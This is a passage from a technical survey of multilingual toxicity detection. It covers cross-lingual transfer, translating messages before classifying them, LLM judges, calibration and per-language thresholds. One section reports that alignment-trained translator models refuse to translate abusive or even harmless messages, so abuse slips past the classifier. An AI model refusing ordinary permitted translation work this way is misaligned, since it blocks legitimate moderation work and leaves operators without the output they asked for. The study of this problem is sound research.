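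Cluster training was the best mixture for most languages. The paper's text gives an average gain of 5.62 points, but the scores in its table give about 2.9. When the experiment was repeated with two smaller Gemma models, the average gains were 2.4 and 2.1 points, which is consistent with the lower figure. Results for individual languages are uncertain. The Persian test, for example, has only 230 texts, so its score could easily be off by 5 points just because of which texts were chosen.

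For at least four languages, the first column matches the score after training on a different language, so it can't be read as a baseline for training on the test language itself. The 80 for Persian is the score after training on Arabic, the 78 for Malay comes from Indonesian, and the Hindi and Bengali figures both come from Urdu. Elsewhere the paper gives 80 for Hindi and 70 for Bengali, apparently the scores with their own training data. Cluster training improved on those scores by 10 points in Hindi and 13 in Bengali.

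A team with no labels in the target language can train on one good source language or on a cluster that leaves the target out. In Bengali, training on Urdu and Hindi gave a score of 73, while Urdu alone gave 79. In Persian, the cluster did better, scoring 83 with Arabic, Urdu and Indonesian together against 80 with Arabic alone. Gemma 3 did better with the best single source than with the full cluster in Hindi, Bengali, Indonesian and Malay. Adding related languages therefore does not reliably help, and a team needs at least a small labelled test set to find out which source works.

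### Language, timing, size and culture

To look for causes, Bokaei and colleagues compared the 182 cross-language transfer scores with three properties of each pair. Transfer had a correlation of 0.46 with linguistic similarity, which was based on a database of grammatical and other features. Its correlation was 0.35 with overlap between the years in which the two datasets were collected, and −0.19 with the difference in their size.

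A rank correlation of 0.46 means that linguistic similarity accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the ranking of pairs. The English, French, Spanish and German datasets come from the same period and are in related languages, so the correlations cannot show which of these helped. All three properties are also the same in both directions, so they cannot explain why transfer between two languages is better in one direction than the other. Training on Indonesian gave 78 on Malay, while training on Malay gave 63 on Indonesian, probably because the Malay dataset is much smaller.

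Some scores go against all three properties.

| Training → test | Macro-F1 | Linguistic similarity | Overlap in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic → Persian | 80 | 0.78 | 0 |
| Indonesian → Persian | 79 | 0.58 | 0 |
| English → Persian | 56 | 0.63 | 0.29 |

Training on Indonesian gave results 23 points better on Persian than training on English, even though English is slightly more similar to Persian, the English dataset overlaps more in time with the Persian one, and the two training sets are the same size. The researchers suggest that shared culture could explain such cases, a hypothesis they base on reading examples.

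In *Culture Matters in Toxic Language Detection in Persian*, Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2025) trained Llama 3 on 8,050 texts in English, Arabic or Indonesian and measured F1 for Persian hate speech. F1 was 57 with English training data, 81 with Arabic and 86 with Indonesian, compared with 62 with Persian. The Persian figure is low partly because that model had to choose between hate, violence, vulgarity and neutral text, whereas the data in the other languages had only two labels. GPT-3.5 improved from 54 to 72 on the same hate category when it had two options instead of four.

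The gap between English and Indonesian is harder to dismiss, but it may reflect topic rather than culture. The English dataset mostly covered hate about sexual orientation and ethnicity, while the Persian, Arabic and Indonesian datasets had more about religion and politics. A dataset of English posts about religious quarrels might have been a better source for Persian. However, the 2026 study reports that Arabic and Urdu helped more than English and French even with religious and political hate, though it gives no counts.

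Turkish fits the cultural explanation poorly. Gemma 3 scored 68 on Turkish after training on German, but only 56 after training on Arabic. Some of what looks like shared culture may also be shared labelling habits. For example, one Malay text labelled "hate" is a complaint about car drivers who crowd motorcycles, and the Indonesian-trained model predicted the same label. A proper test would use datasets from culturally different countries, with the same topics and labelling rules. Until someone runs such a test, similarities in topic and labelling are at least as plausible an explanation as culture.

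### CREST: 13 training languages for 100

Language clusters can also guide the choice of training data before anyone has measured transfer. Bansal and Mishra (2025) of Repello AI did this for *CREST*, a safety classifier meant for 100 languages. They translated a set of harmful prompts into all 100, ran the translations through XLM-R, and averaged the vectors for each language. An algorithm then sorted these averages into eight clusters. They chose one or two well-resourced languages from each cluster, 13 in total, and trained CREST on translations of an English safety dataset with 30,000 examples. The larger version of CREST has about 0.5 billion parameters.

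One experiment compared transfer within and across language clusters. Models trained on Hindi, Chinese or both were each tested on six languages from the Indic cluster and six from the East and Southeast Asian cluster. The scores are average F1 for unsafe text.

| Training language | Indic languages | East and Southeast Asian languages |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 86.3 | 85.1 |
| Chinese | 82.7 | 85.8 |
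| Both | 87.6 | 87.4 |

Training inside the cluster was better by 3.6 points for the Indic languages but by only 0.8 for the others, so the clusters mattered less than one would expect from the name "cluster-guided transfer". Translating the training data into the target language added little. In Assamese, a model trained on Assamese scored 84.7 and one trained on Hindi scored 83.9. In Sindhi, the Hindi-trained model scored slightly higher than the Sindhi-trained one.

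CREST's larger version averaged between 82.6 and 86.3 in 11 languages that were missing from its training data, including Hausa, Pashto and Sinhala, compared with 86.3 in English. These averages are limited evidence of transfer because three of the six tests (HarmBench, StrongReject and RedTeam2k) contain only harmful prompts, so a classifier that flagged everything would score 100 on them. JBB-Behaviors is more informative because it pairs harmful requests with an equal number of harmless ones, and flagging everything would score 67. On that test, the smaller version of CREST scored 66 in Hausa and 62 in Thai, and the larger version scored 71 and 69.

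The tests in those 11 languages were all machine-translated, like the training data. On Cultural Kaleidoscope, a test built around local norms rather than translated prompts, the larger CREST model scored 57, the smaller one 69, and the 2.5-billion-parameter PolyGuard 76. Bansal and Mishra acknowledge that this result shows the limits of relying on translation. CREST is good evidence that a classifier can recognise the same dangerous request in many languages, but much weaker evidence that it can recognise abuse originally written in those languages.

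### How many labelled examples are enough

A few labeled examples in the target language can recover much of the performance lost in transfer. In Nozza's experiment, adding about 25 Italian tweets, or 1% of the Italian training data, raised the score for hate against women from 44 to 66.

Röttger and colleagues studied this in Spanish, Portuguese, Italian, Arabic and Hindi. They fine-tuned XLM-T on 10 to 2,000 examples in the target language, in some cases after training it on 20,000 English ones. They repeated each experiment with ten random samples, because results from a sample as small as 20 can depend on which examples are drawn.

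The models were tested on other texts from the same dataset as the training examples and on Multilingual HateCheck. The latter has about 3,000 short cases per language, covering different kinds of hate as well as harmless sentences that resemble it. The table gives macro-F1 for models trained first on English, by the number of target-language examples.

| Language | Same dataset: 20 | 200 | 2,000 | HateCheck: 20 | 200 | 2,000 |
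|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 66 | 75 | 82 | 83 | 82 | 80 |
| Portuguese | 63 | 70 | 72 | 76 | 77 | 76 |
| Italian | 63 | 73 | 77 | 79 | 80 | 75 |
| Arabic | 52 | 66 | 70 | 60 | 50 | 31 |
| Hindi | 52 | 56 | 60 | 57 | 53 | 33 |

On the same-dataset tests, scores rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of examples, N:

macro-F1 = a + b ln N

For Spanish, b was 3.63 points, so each doubling of the data added 3.63 × ln 2, or about 2.5 points. Going from 20 to 200 examples should add 8.4 points, and so should going from 200 to 2,000. The second step takes 1,800 new labels instead of 180, so each label adds a tenth as much on average.

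English training mattered most when target-language labels were scarce. With 20 Spanish examples, XLM-T scored 48 in Spanish without English training, 18 points lower than with it. With 2,000 examples the difference was only 1 point, and a model pretrained specifically on Spanish did slightly better than either version of XLM-T.

In Arabic and Hindi, training on more examples from the same dataset improved the models' scores on that dataset but sharply lowered their scores on HateCheck, where they increasingly tended to classify everything as harmless. The Arabic dataset focuses on hatred between Islamic sects. The Hindi tweets were collected through hashtags about Covid and Indian politics, and only 12% of them are hateful. Röttger and colleagues therefore recommend starting with a small labelled set, checking whether more labels help, and collecting texts in several different ways.

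Later researchers have improved only modestly on English-first training. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Natural Language Inference for Hate Speech Detection*, Goldzycher, Preisig and colleagues (2023) had a model judge whether a text implies a statement such as "this is hateful". This method outperformed English-first training only when the English data did not match the kind of text in the test.

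Ghorbanpour, Dementieva and Fraser (2025) selected the foreign examples more carefully in *Data-Efficient Hate Speech Detection via Cross-Lingual Nearest Neighbor Retrieval*. They collected about 266,000 labelled texts in several languages and picked those whose vectors were closest to the vectors of the few target-language examples. Trained on 20 Italian examples alone, XLM-T scored 54. Adding 200 retrieved texts raised this to 67, compared with 65 for English-first training, but adding 20,000 raised it only to 60. Averaged over all amounts of target data, the best retrieval setting beat English-first training by 0.3 to 1.4 points in six of eight languages and did worse in Spanish and Turkish.

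A few hundred varied examples therefore seem a sensible first target for a new language. Testing requires additional labelled texts. Röttger and colleagues set aside up to 2,500 per language for tuning and testing, more than they ever used for training.

### Implied abuse

Abuse detection transfers best between languages when the abuse is explicit. In the 14-language study, a model trained on Persian flagged a French post that told a "filthy race" to die. A death wish means much the same in any language, so its vector is likely to be close to those of similar threats in the training data.

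A model trained on Spanish missed a Chinese post saying that the Yang family had ruined an emperor's lifelong reputation. The post alludes to the story of an eighth-century emperor and his consort Yang to disparage women. Even a perfect translation would contain no insult. Classifying the post correctly requires knowledge of the story and how people use it, which labelled Spanish tweets are unlikely to provide. Training on Korean worked better on subtle Chinese posts like this one, although Bokaei and colleagues give examples rather than a detection rate.

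Slurs are an exception to the rule that explicit abuse usually transfers well between languages. Only people who know a slur will recognize it, and it may have no counterpart in the training data. When Montariol and colleagues tested XLM-R on HateCheck, moving from same-language training to zero-shot transfer lowered scores on cases with slurs by 15 points for the models trained on hate against immigrants and 17 for those trained on hate against women. Scores on threats changed by less than 3 points either way. A list of local slurs could fill part of this gap with little effort, but it would not help detect abuse that contains no slurs.

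### Code-mixed text

Mixing languages can also change a classifier's decision when the meaning stays the same. *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* (2026) compares decisions on English sentences and their code-mixed versions. A system allowed the harmless sentence "Pacific Islanders are an indigenous racial group" but flagged "Pacific Islanders oru racial group indigenous", which has a Tamil word and a different word order. The system may have given more weight to the name of the ethnic group when the grammar around it was unfamiliar.

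The shift sometimes helped, because hateful sentences that the system had wrongly allowed in English also moved towards review or flagging when code-mixed. Code-mixing therefore made this system stricter in general, rather than helping abuse get past it. The size of the effect depended on the classifier, and one sent almost everything to human review. The rewritten sentences can be stilted, so people's own mixed writing might give different results.

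The larger version of CREST scored an F1 of 92 on a set of code-mixed attack prompts, compared with 77 for Llama Guard 3 and 53 for DuoGuard. But attack prompts are harmful by design, so a classifier that flagged all code-mixed text as harmful would also score well. A useful test needs to include harmless code-mixed sentences too.

Training on text that mixes two languages seems to help more than training on either language alone. *Neither Here Nor There* (2026) tested encoders on Hindi, English and a mixture of the two. On a sentiment task, a version of mBERT adapted to mixed text scored 75 on English and 55 on mixed text after training on English. After training on mixed text, it scored 71 on English and 72 on mixed text.

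## Translating text into English before classifying it

A developer with no labelled data in a language can translate each incoming message into English and run an English classifier on the translation, a method called translate-test. English classifiers have the most labelled training data, and a single classifier can serve every language the translator covers.

### One insult, two translations

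The Spanish insult *No tienes dos dedos de frente* literally means "You don't have two fingers of forehead" and is used to call someone stupid. To classify it, the system first identifies the language as Spanish. A translator then turns the sentence into English, an English classifier scores the translation, and the system applies the resulting decision to the Spanish original. The scores below are invented.

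| Translation | Score | Decision at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| "You haven't got half a brain" | 0.88 | flag |
| "You're not very sensible" | 0.14 | pass |

Both scores are reasonable for the English sentences. A better classifier would not have helped, because the second translation lost the insult. In translated training data, a softened insult is one bad example among thousands, but when messages are translated before classification, it leads directly to a wrong decision about a real message. Dan and colleagues warn that such errors are a particular risk with dialect, code-mixed text and languages with complex word forms.

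### Seventeen languages, with and without translation

*Translate, then Detect* (Bell, Sánchez and colleagues, 2025) compares translating text before classifying it with classifying it directly, in 17 languages. The researchers, most of them at Meta, used ten datasets of texts that people had written and labelled. They tested eight open classifiers and five translators: GPT-4o, NLLB, Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B and a version of that Llama model fine-tuned for translation. They measured AUC, so they did not have to choose thresholds.

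The table gives the AUC of the best translation pipeline and the best direct classifier for each language, with the languages in order of how much web text they have. Some direct classifiers were trained on part of the same dataset as the test examples, which gave them an advantage, while others were trained only on different data.

| Language | Web documents (millions) | Direct, trained on other data | Direct, trained on the same dataset | Translated |
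|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 605 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| German | 428 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Spanish | 406 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| French | 333 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Italian | 219 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Portuguese | 190 | 0.69 | – | 0.79 |
| Turkish | 89 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Arabic | 58 | 0.92 | – | 0.89 |
| Ukrainian | 48 | 0.64 | – | 0.85 |
| Thai | 36 | 0.57 | – | 0.67 |
| Hindi | 21 | 0.46 | – | 0.44 |
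| Hebrew | 14 | 0.44 | – | 0.44 |
| Tamil | 5 | 0.42 | – | 0.44 |
| Malayalam | 3 | 0.38 | – | 0.45 |
| Telugu | 3 | 0.43 | – | 0.49 |
| Kannada | 2 | 0.42 | – | 0.45 |
| Amharic | 0.3 | – | 0.88 | 0.99 |

Translating text into English before classifying it outperformed classifiers trained on other datasets in 13 of 16 languages. It also outperformed classifiers trained on the same dataset as the test texts in three of seven languages, even though those classifiers had the advantage of learning from texts with the same source and labelling rules.

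Six languages, from Hindi to Kannada in the table, have scores below 0.5 with and without translation, which is worse than guessing. Harmless texts in these languages tended to score higher than toxic ones, so the four of translation's 13 wins that come from them mean very little. Five of the six languages come from a single dataset, so one possible explanation is that its labels were accidentally reversed. Translation won in nine of the other ten languages, so the main finding does not depend on the doubtful scores.

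The Amharic score of 0.99 is also surprising because Llama 3.1 8B translated the text, and the same model wrote very poorly in African languages in the AfriGuard tests. Someone should repeat the test on another Amharic dataset before anyone relies on this result.

### The best of many combinations

Picking the best pipeline for each language favours the approach with more pipelines. Four of the eight classifiers support English, so pairing them with five translators gave 20 translation pipelines. Direct classification had far fewer options. For example, only one of the classifiers covers Thai.

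If every pipeline had a true AUC of 0.80 and measured scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 0.02, the highest of 20 independent scores would average about 0.84. The real effect of chance is probably smaller, because pipelines that share a translator or a classifier tend to do well or badly together. But Bell and colleagues also used the test results to choose the winners, which a team with no labelled data cannot do.

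They therefore ran a second comparison in which the same classifier, multilingual DistilBERT, scored both the original text and its English translation. The classifier did better on the translation in 12 of 16 languages, or in eight of ten excluding languages with below-chance scores. This is a fairer test, although the researchers still picked the best translator for each language afterwards. For most of the languages, it also directly compares translate-test with zero-shot transfer.

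### Why better translation helps more

To find out where translation helps most, Bell and colleagues used the same two classifiers throughout, the English version of Detoxify for the translations and multilingual DistilBERT for the originals. For all four translators, the advantage of translating was greater in languages with more web text. It also increased with translation quality, as measured automatically. The advantage was most sensitive to both factors with NLLB, the only one of the four that is not a general-purpose language model.

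The two trends probably have the same cause. A translation model trained on little Kannada text has few examples of Kannada insults to learn from, so it is more likely to soften them, translate them word for word or miss them, which leaves the English classifier with no insult to detect. The shortage of text also hurts a direct classifier, but translation adds a second source of errors. Translate-test therefore tends to help least in the languages where labelled data are scarcest, and Bell and colleagues acknowledge that it could widen the gap between languages.

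The evidence for this pattern is weaker than the reasoning behind it. The comparison by amount of web text covers 12 languages, including all six with scores below chance. In the ten other languages of the main comparison, the gains do not follow the amount of text. AUC rose by 0.21 in Ukrainian and Turkish, but by only 0.09 in Russian and 0.03 in Spanish. The comparison by translation quality includes only one of the languages with scores below chance, but it covers just seven languages. The datasets also differ in their sources and definitions, so some of the variation between languages may be unrelated to translation.

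### Translators that refuse

Language models often translate well, but alignment training can make them refuse to translate abuse. The classifier gives a polite refusal such as "I can't help with that" a low toxicity score, so the abusive original gets through. Even a low refusal rate can matter. If 15% of messages are toxic and the translator refuses 5% of all messages, all of them toxic, a third of the toxic messages never reach the classifier.

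Bell and colleagues counted a translation as a refusal if Minos, a classifier that detects refusals, gave it a probability above 0.95. Llama 3.1 8B refused most often in Thai, up to about 20% of the time. It refused at most about 5% of the time in the other 16 languages, and at most about 0.3% in eight of them, including Amharic, Kannada and Tamil. The model may refuse less in those languages because it recognises less of the abuse, in which case its translations probably miss some of it too.

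People then checked a small sample of the outputs that Minos had flagged. All the Thai and German ones were real refusals, compared with 75% in Malayalam, 70% in Ukrainian and 40% in Levantine Arabic. The true refusal rates in some languages are therefore probably even lower than measured.

Fine-tuning the same Llama model on translation examples reduced refusals in every language, and the new version translated every text in the checked sample. AUC rose in 11 of 17 languages, mainly high-resource ones. In some low-resource languages, fine-tuning made detection worse. The original model had rarely refused in most of those, so reducing refusals could help little.

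An operator could also treat a refusal as a warning sign and send the message to a human reviewer. This would produce some false alarms, because models also refuse to translate harmless text. *MultiSlav* (2025) tested two older models on a standard translation test set. GPT-3.5 returned nothing for 0.55% of the translations and PaLM-2 for 0.12%. One sentence, about an apartment that exploded when an official arrived, came out correctly in Polish but triggered the safety filter in Czech. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) examines a similar problem, in which models refuse to rewrite hate speech as neutral text.

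### Small classifiers and language-model judges

A general-purpose language model can replace the classifier if it is prompted to judge whether a text is toxic. Bell and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B as a judge, using a short prompt to answer "toxic" or "not toxic". They compared the judge on the original text, the judge on a translation, and the English Detoxify classifier on the same translation. Llama also did all the translating. They measured accuracy rather than AUC, because AUC requires a score and the judge gives only a label.

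Translating text into English and then applying the small classifier performed best in six of the seven languages with the least text. The judge also did better on translations than on originals in six of these seven. The three methods performed more similarly in the other languages.

This result is weak evidence against judges. Six of the seven languages are the ones with AUC scores below chance. If reversed labels caused those scores, the correct ranking in those languages would be the reverse of the reported one. Llama 3.1 8B is also a small model from 2024, and models of that size were often poor judges of low-resource languages. In *AfriHate* (2025), Mistral 7B averaged a macro-F1 of 13 across 15 African languages when it received no examples, while SetFit, a method based on a small encoder, scored 37.

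Recent large models are much better. In *To Jev or Not?*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026) tested GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna on four English hate speech datasets. This effectively tests the step after translation, classifying English text. The table gives macro-F1 scores out of 100 for GPT-6 Sol and for DistilBERT classifiers that the researchers trained themselves.

| Test texts | GPT-6 Sol | DistilBERT trained on the same dataset | DistilBERT trained on social media comments |
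|---|---|---|---|
| Written to fool classifiers | 90 | 80 | 43 |
| HateCheck | 98 | – | 27 |
| Social media comments | 68 | at least 80 | at least 80 |

The small classifier did best on comments like those in its training data but failed badly on the other two tests. A classifier in a translate-test pipeline usually faces text unlike its training data, because it learned from comments written in English and has to score translations of messages from elsewhere. A strong judge is therefore likely to be the better choice for that step, unless the team can train a classifier on suitable examples. Bell and colleagues expect that training on translated text would help, but they tested no classifiers trained that way.

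Strong models can also judge many languages without translation, as most of the commercial models did in the AfriGuard study, but some languages remain difficult. *SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on short sentences in Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. Accuracy was lowest in Tagalog, and the models did poorly on implied hate and on counter-speech, which quotes or mentions hate to oppose it. Slang was the hardest kind of test, as it often is for translators.

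The main training language of the model doing the classifying also matters. *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (2026) studied posts about otome games, romance games aimed at women. Language models detected toxicity much better than Perspective API and OpenAI's moderation service, particularly when the model was trained mainly in the platform's language. The researchers chose DeepSeek-V3 for posts on the Chinese site Weibo and GPT-4o-mini for Reddit. If a language has a strong model of its own, using that model may be better than translating.

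Judges also vary in how strict they are. On human-labelled posts in *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), GPT-5-mini caught 98% of the toxic ones, but half of the posts it flagged were harmless. GPT-5.4-mini agreed best with the human labels overall (kappa 0.72). A judge that returns only a label has no threshold to adjust, so an operator who finds it too strict has to change the instructions or the model. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.1 showed the same kind of imbalance on random tweets in eight languages, achieving high recall only with very low precision.

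Training still helps when labelled data exist. In the 14-language study by Bokaei and colleagues, fine-tuned models with 4 to 8 billion parameters beat GPT-4o, which had received no training examples. GPT-4o is now an old model, so the gap may have narrowed. None of these studies repeated the 17-language comparison with a judge model from 2026, so it is unclear whether translating first would still help such a model.

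### Delay, cost and privacy

In a translate-test pipeline, classification is usually faster than translation because the translation model has to write out the whole message in English, one token at a time. *Comparative Efficiency Analysis of Lightweight Transformer Models* (2026) reports a classification time of 2.7 milliseconds per text for DistilBERT on a cyberbullying dataset.

Paschalides and colleagues timed toxicity verdicts but not translation. GPT-6 Sol took a median of 1,426 milliseconds to return one short verdict, GPT-5.6 Luna took 844, and an encoder on the researchers' own server took 48. A full translation from either GPT model would probably take longer than a verdict, especially for a long chatbot reply.

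Translation also makes it harder to check a reply while the chatbot is writing it. In a German subordinate clause, for example, the verb usually comes last, so the translator may have to wait for it or guess. Waiting delays the check, and a wrong guess could create or hide an insult.

The same study recorded costs of $1.177 per 1,000 texts for GPT-6 Sol and $0.120 for GPT-5.6 Luna. If the translator is a large commercial model, adding a small classifier saves almost nothing, since the same model could classify the text in the same request. The small classifier clearly saves money only when the operator runs an inexpensive translator itself.

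Using the expensive model less often also saves money. In an exploratory test, Paschalides and colleagues sent GPT-6 Sol only the texts about which their fast encoder was least confident, which raised macro-F1 on all three datasets. A multilingual system could classify every message directly and translate only the doubtful ones. As with PGuard, though, abuse that the first classifier missed would never reach the second step, and this would happen most often in languages the classifier handles poorly.

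Sending messages to an outside translation service also exposes them to another company, which is a serious concern for private conversations. Operators can avoid this by running an open translator on their own machines, but they may lose some accuracy. In the study by Bell and colleagues, GPT-4o was the only translator that required an outside service. It was part of the best pipeline in nine of the 17 languages. NLLB was not part of the best pipeline in any.

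Newer direct classifiers avoid the extra step. *Omnilingual MT* reports an average AUC of 0.86 for OmniTOX, compared with 0.80 for the older MuTox. Even when trained only on English and Spanish, OmniTOX averaged 0.82 across 30 languages. Bell and colleagues did not include OmniTOX in their comparison, so translation's advantage over the older open classifiers may not hold against it. A team choosing between the two methods could test both on a few hundred labelled messages from its own users.

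## Choosing a threshold, and how detectors do on ordinary traffic

An operator usually has to decide how high a score must be before the system intervenes, whether the system classifies text directly or translates it first. *Toxic Bias* (Nogara, Pierri and colleagues, 2023) puts the usual threshold for toxicity scores between 0.5 and 0.7. A threshold in that range can work well in one language and badly in another.

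### What a score of 0.8 means

A classifier is calibrated if its scores match the actual frequencies, so that about 80% of the texts with scores near 0.8 are toxic. The usual measure of how far a classifier falls short of this is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers group its predictions by confidence, which is the probability it gives to the label it chose. They then compare each group's average confidence with the share of its predictions that were correct:

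ECE = sum over groups of (share of texts in the group) × |share correct − average confidence|

Suppose a classifier makes 80 predictions with an average confidence of 0.95 and gets 85% of them right. It makes 20 more with an average confidence of 0.60 and gets 60% right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8%.

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, measured the expected calibration error (ECE) of nine guard models. The lowest average ECE was 14.4% on prompts and 11.4% on replies. The models tended to be overconfident, and several gave most of their predictions a confidence above 90%. A high F1 did not guarantee good calibration. On one set of attack prompts, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% but an ECE of 34.9%.

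A common correction is temperature scaling, which divides the classifier's raw output z by a constant T before the sigmoid function turns it into a score:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T))

With T = 2, a score of 0.95 becomes 0.81. Developers choose the T that best fits a labelled sample. The correction makes the scores more accurate as probabilities, but it doesn't help the classifier tell toxic text from harmless text, because the texts stay ranked in the same order.

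### One threshold, different error rates

Nogara and colleagues took 10,000 German tweets about Covid vaccines, machine-translated them into English, and scored both versions with Perspective API in late 2023. At the recommended threshold of 0.7, a moderator would have removed ten times more tweets in German than in English.

German text also scored higher than English when the researchers translated Italian tweets into both languages, which makes it less likely that translation had simply softened the English versions. Even German Wikipedia summaries scored higher than English ones. In a separate sample of tweets from German-speaking countries, a few exact values made up more than 10% of the scores, which suggests a fault in the model rather than ruder conversation.

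Classifiers can have different problems in other languages. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes how guard models can learn to give text a higher unsafe score just because it is in a non-Latin script. In a language that the classifier handles poorly, insults may instead get middling scores.

Calibration does not solve that last problem. Suppose a classifier scores Spanish insults around 0.9 and Amharic ones around 0.6, and that 90% and 60% of the Spanish and Amharic texts with those scores, respectively, are toxic. The scores are calibrated in both languages, but a threshold of 0.7 would catch the Spanish insults and miss the Amharic ones.

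The best recent evidence on shared thresholds comes from decision models, which are language models fine-tuned to give a probability for each possible answer to a question. In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested 25 of them in 14 languages on many tasks, including toxicity detection. For each model, they found the confidence threshold at which 95% of accepted English answers were correct. At the same threshold, an average of 92.6% of accepted answers were correct in the other languages and 90.0% in Tamil, so accepted answers were wrong twice as often in Tamil as in English.

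The models' accuracy fell by 3.5 points on average outside English, but their confidence fell by only 1.8. The mismatch was largest for safety tasks in Swahili, where overconfidence grew by 11.6 points.

Two other recent studies found the same problem in general decision tasks. In *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026), the threshold that kept errors within 5% ranged from 0.44 to 0.94 across languages (0.52 for English). *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) found that a 95% accuracy guarantee calibrated on US English did not hold in other languages, and concludes that a system needs a calibration sample in each language it serves.

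### Setting a threshold from native examples

An operator can set a threshold for each language in five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of messages in that language from the system's own traffic, and have native speakers label them.
2. Choose the highest acceptable false positive rate, such as 0.5%.
3. Rank the harmless messages by score. If there are 2,000, a rate of 0.5% allows ten false positives, so the threshold goes between the tenth and eleventh highest scores.
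4. Measure recall at that threshold on toxic messages. A random sample will contain too few, so add some from user reports and other sources.
5. Check both rates on labelled messages that played no part in setting the threshold.

The added toxic messages don't affect the false positive rate, which depends only on harmless ones. But they may make recall look too high, because obvious abuse is easier to report and search for than coded insults.

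Translated examples are a poor substitute for native ones. Du and colleagues found that decision models did better on language-model translations than on human translations of the same test questions in all 23 comparisons. A threshold set on machine-translated messages may therefore produce more errors on real ones.

The number of examples needed depends on how rare the errors should be. In the same study, 50 labelled examples per language raised the accuracy of accepted answers to 93.7%, 200 to 94.7%, and 500 to 94.9%, almost the target. A false positive rate of 0.5% is harder to estimate precisely. Ten false positives among 2,000 harmless messages are compatible with a true rate from about 0.2% to 0.9%.

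Separate thresholds also leave many questions unanswered. To restore 95% accuracy, the models could answer only 73% of the questions on average and 60% of the Tamil ones, compared with 85% in English. The rest would have to go to a person or another system. Reducing the number of doubtful cases requires a better classifier, because a better threshold can only limit the errors in a language.

### When hateful text is rare

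A false positive rate of 5% sounds low, but almost all ordinary text is harmless. Suppose 0.7% of 100,000 texts are hateful, which makes 700 hateful texts and 99,300 others. A detector with 90% recall would give these results at two false positive rates:

| | False positive rate 5% | False positive rate 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful texts found | 630 | 630 |
| Hateful texts missed | 70 | 70 |
| False alarms | 4,965 | about 497 |
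| Precision | 11% | 56% |

The general formula, where b is the share of texts that are hateful, is:

precision = recall × b / (recall × b + false positive rate × (1 − b))

The same detector as in the first column would have a precision of 95% on a benchmark with equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts. To reach 90% precision on the ordinary texts, it would need a false positive rate of about 0.07%, or one harmless text in 1,400. Recall is fixed at 90% in both columns, but in practice a higher threshold would miss more of the hateful texts.

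When abuse is rare, scores calibrated on data with more of it are also too high. If a classifier's scores are accurate on data that is half toxic, a score of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1 that the text is toxic. In traffic where 0.7% of texts are toxic, multiplying those odds by 0.007/0.993 gives a probability of 2.7%. A text would need a score of about 0.993 to be as likely toxic as harmless. This calculation assumes that the toxic texts are of the same kinds in the data and the traffic, and that the harmless texts are too, which is rarely quite true.

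### HateDay: a day of tweets

Tonneau and colleagues built HateDay to measure how detectors perform on ordinary posts. They drew 12 random samples of 20,000 tweets each from about 375 million posted within 24 hours in September 2022. Eight samples each cover one language (Arabic, English, French, German, Indonesian, Portuguese, Spanish or Turkish), and the other four each cover one country (India, Kenya, Nigeria or the United States).

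Three annotators followed detailed guidelines to label every tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral, and each tweet was given the majority label. All three agreed on 93.4% of tweets, most of which were plainly neutral.

The researchers tested Perspective API's score for identity attacks, up to five open classifiers per language or country, and two general language models with 8 billion parameters. They ran the same systems on existing academic datasets and, for languages that HateCheck covers, on its short test sentences. Mean average precision was 87.2% on HateCheck, 40% on the academic datasets and 9.4% on HateDay. The table shows the best-performing system on each HateDay sample, with average precision in per cent.

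| Sample | Best system on HateDay | Academic datasets | HateCheck | HateDay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | Perspective API | 40.1 | 96.9 | 37.7 |
| Spanish | Perspective API | 50.9 | 96.0 | 34.1 |
| German | open classifier | 64.3 | 97.2 | 19.3 |
| Portuguese | Perspective API | 30.9 | 94.6 | 14.5 |
| Indonesian | Perspective API | 65.5 | – | 11.1 |
| Arabic | Perspective API | 18.7 | 89.6 | 10.2 |
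| English | Perspective API | 58.9 | 95.1 | 10.1 |
| Turkish | Perspective API | 31.4 | – | 6.5 |
| India | Perspective API | 61.9 | – | 42.9 |
| Nigeria | open classifier | 65.7 | – | 30.9 |
| United States | Perspective API | 58.9 | – | 12.3 |
| Kenya | Perspective API | 31.6 | – | 9.1 |

The best systems averaged 23.1% for the five European languages and 9.3% for the other three. French and Spanish account for much of that difference. The systems scored about the same on English, the language with the most labelled data, as on Arabic and Indonesian. The estimates are imprecise because the samples contain so little hate. The Arabic figure has a margin of error of 5.6 points, and only 31 of the Kenyan tweets were hateful.

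Part of the drop from HateCheck to HateDay comes from the lower share of hateful texts. A detector that ranked texts at random would have an average precision about equal to that share, which is roughly 70% on HateCheck and 0.7% on HateDay. A score of 9.4% on HateDay is therefore far better than guessing. But real traffic has the same imbalance, so an operator who acted on these rankings would still act mostly on tweets that are not hateful. The best detector could not keep both precision and recall above 50% in any sample.

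### Why the detectors did badly

The most common problem was ordinary rudeness, such as "Stop spewing rubbish, fool", which annotators called offensive but not hateful. Offensive tweets outnumbered hateful ones by between 2.5 and 19 to 1, depending on the language or country, and on average made up about a third of the detectors' 50 top-ranked tweets.

For many chatbots, flagging that sentence would not be an error, because the operator wants to stop toxic replies. HateDay's headline figures measure how well detectors find hate speech, so they probably understate how well the same systems would find toxicity in general.

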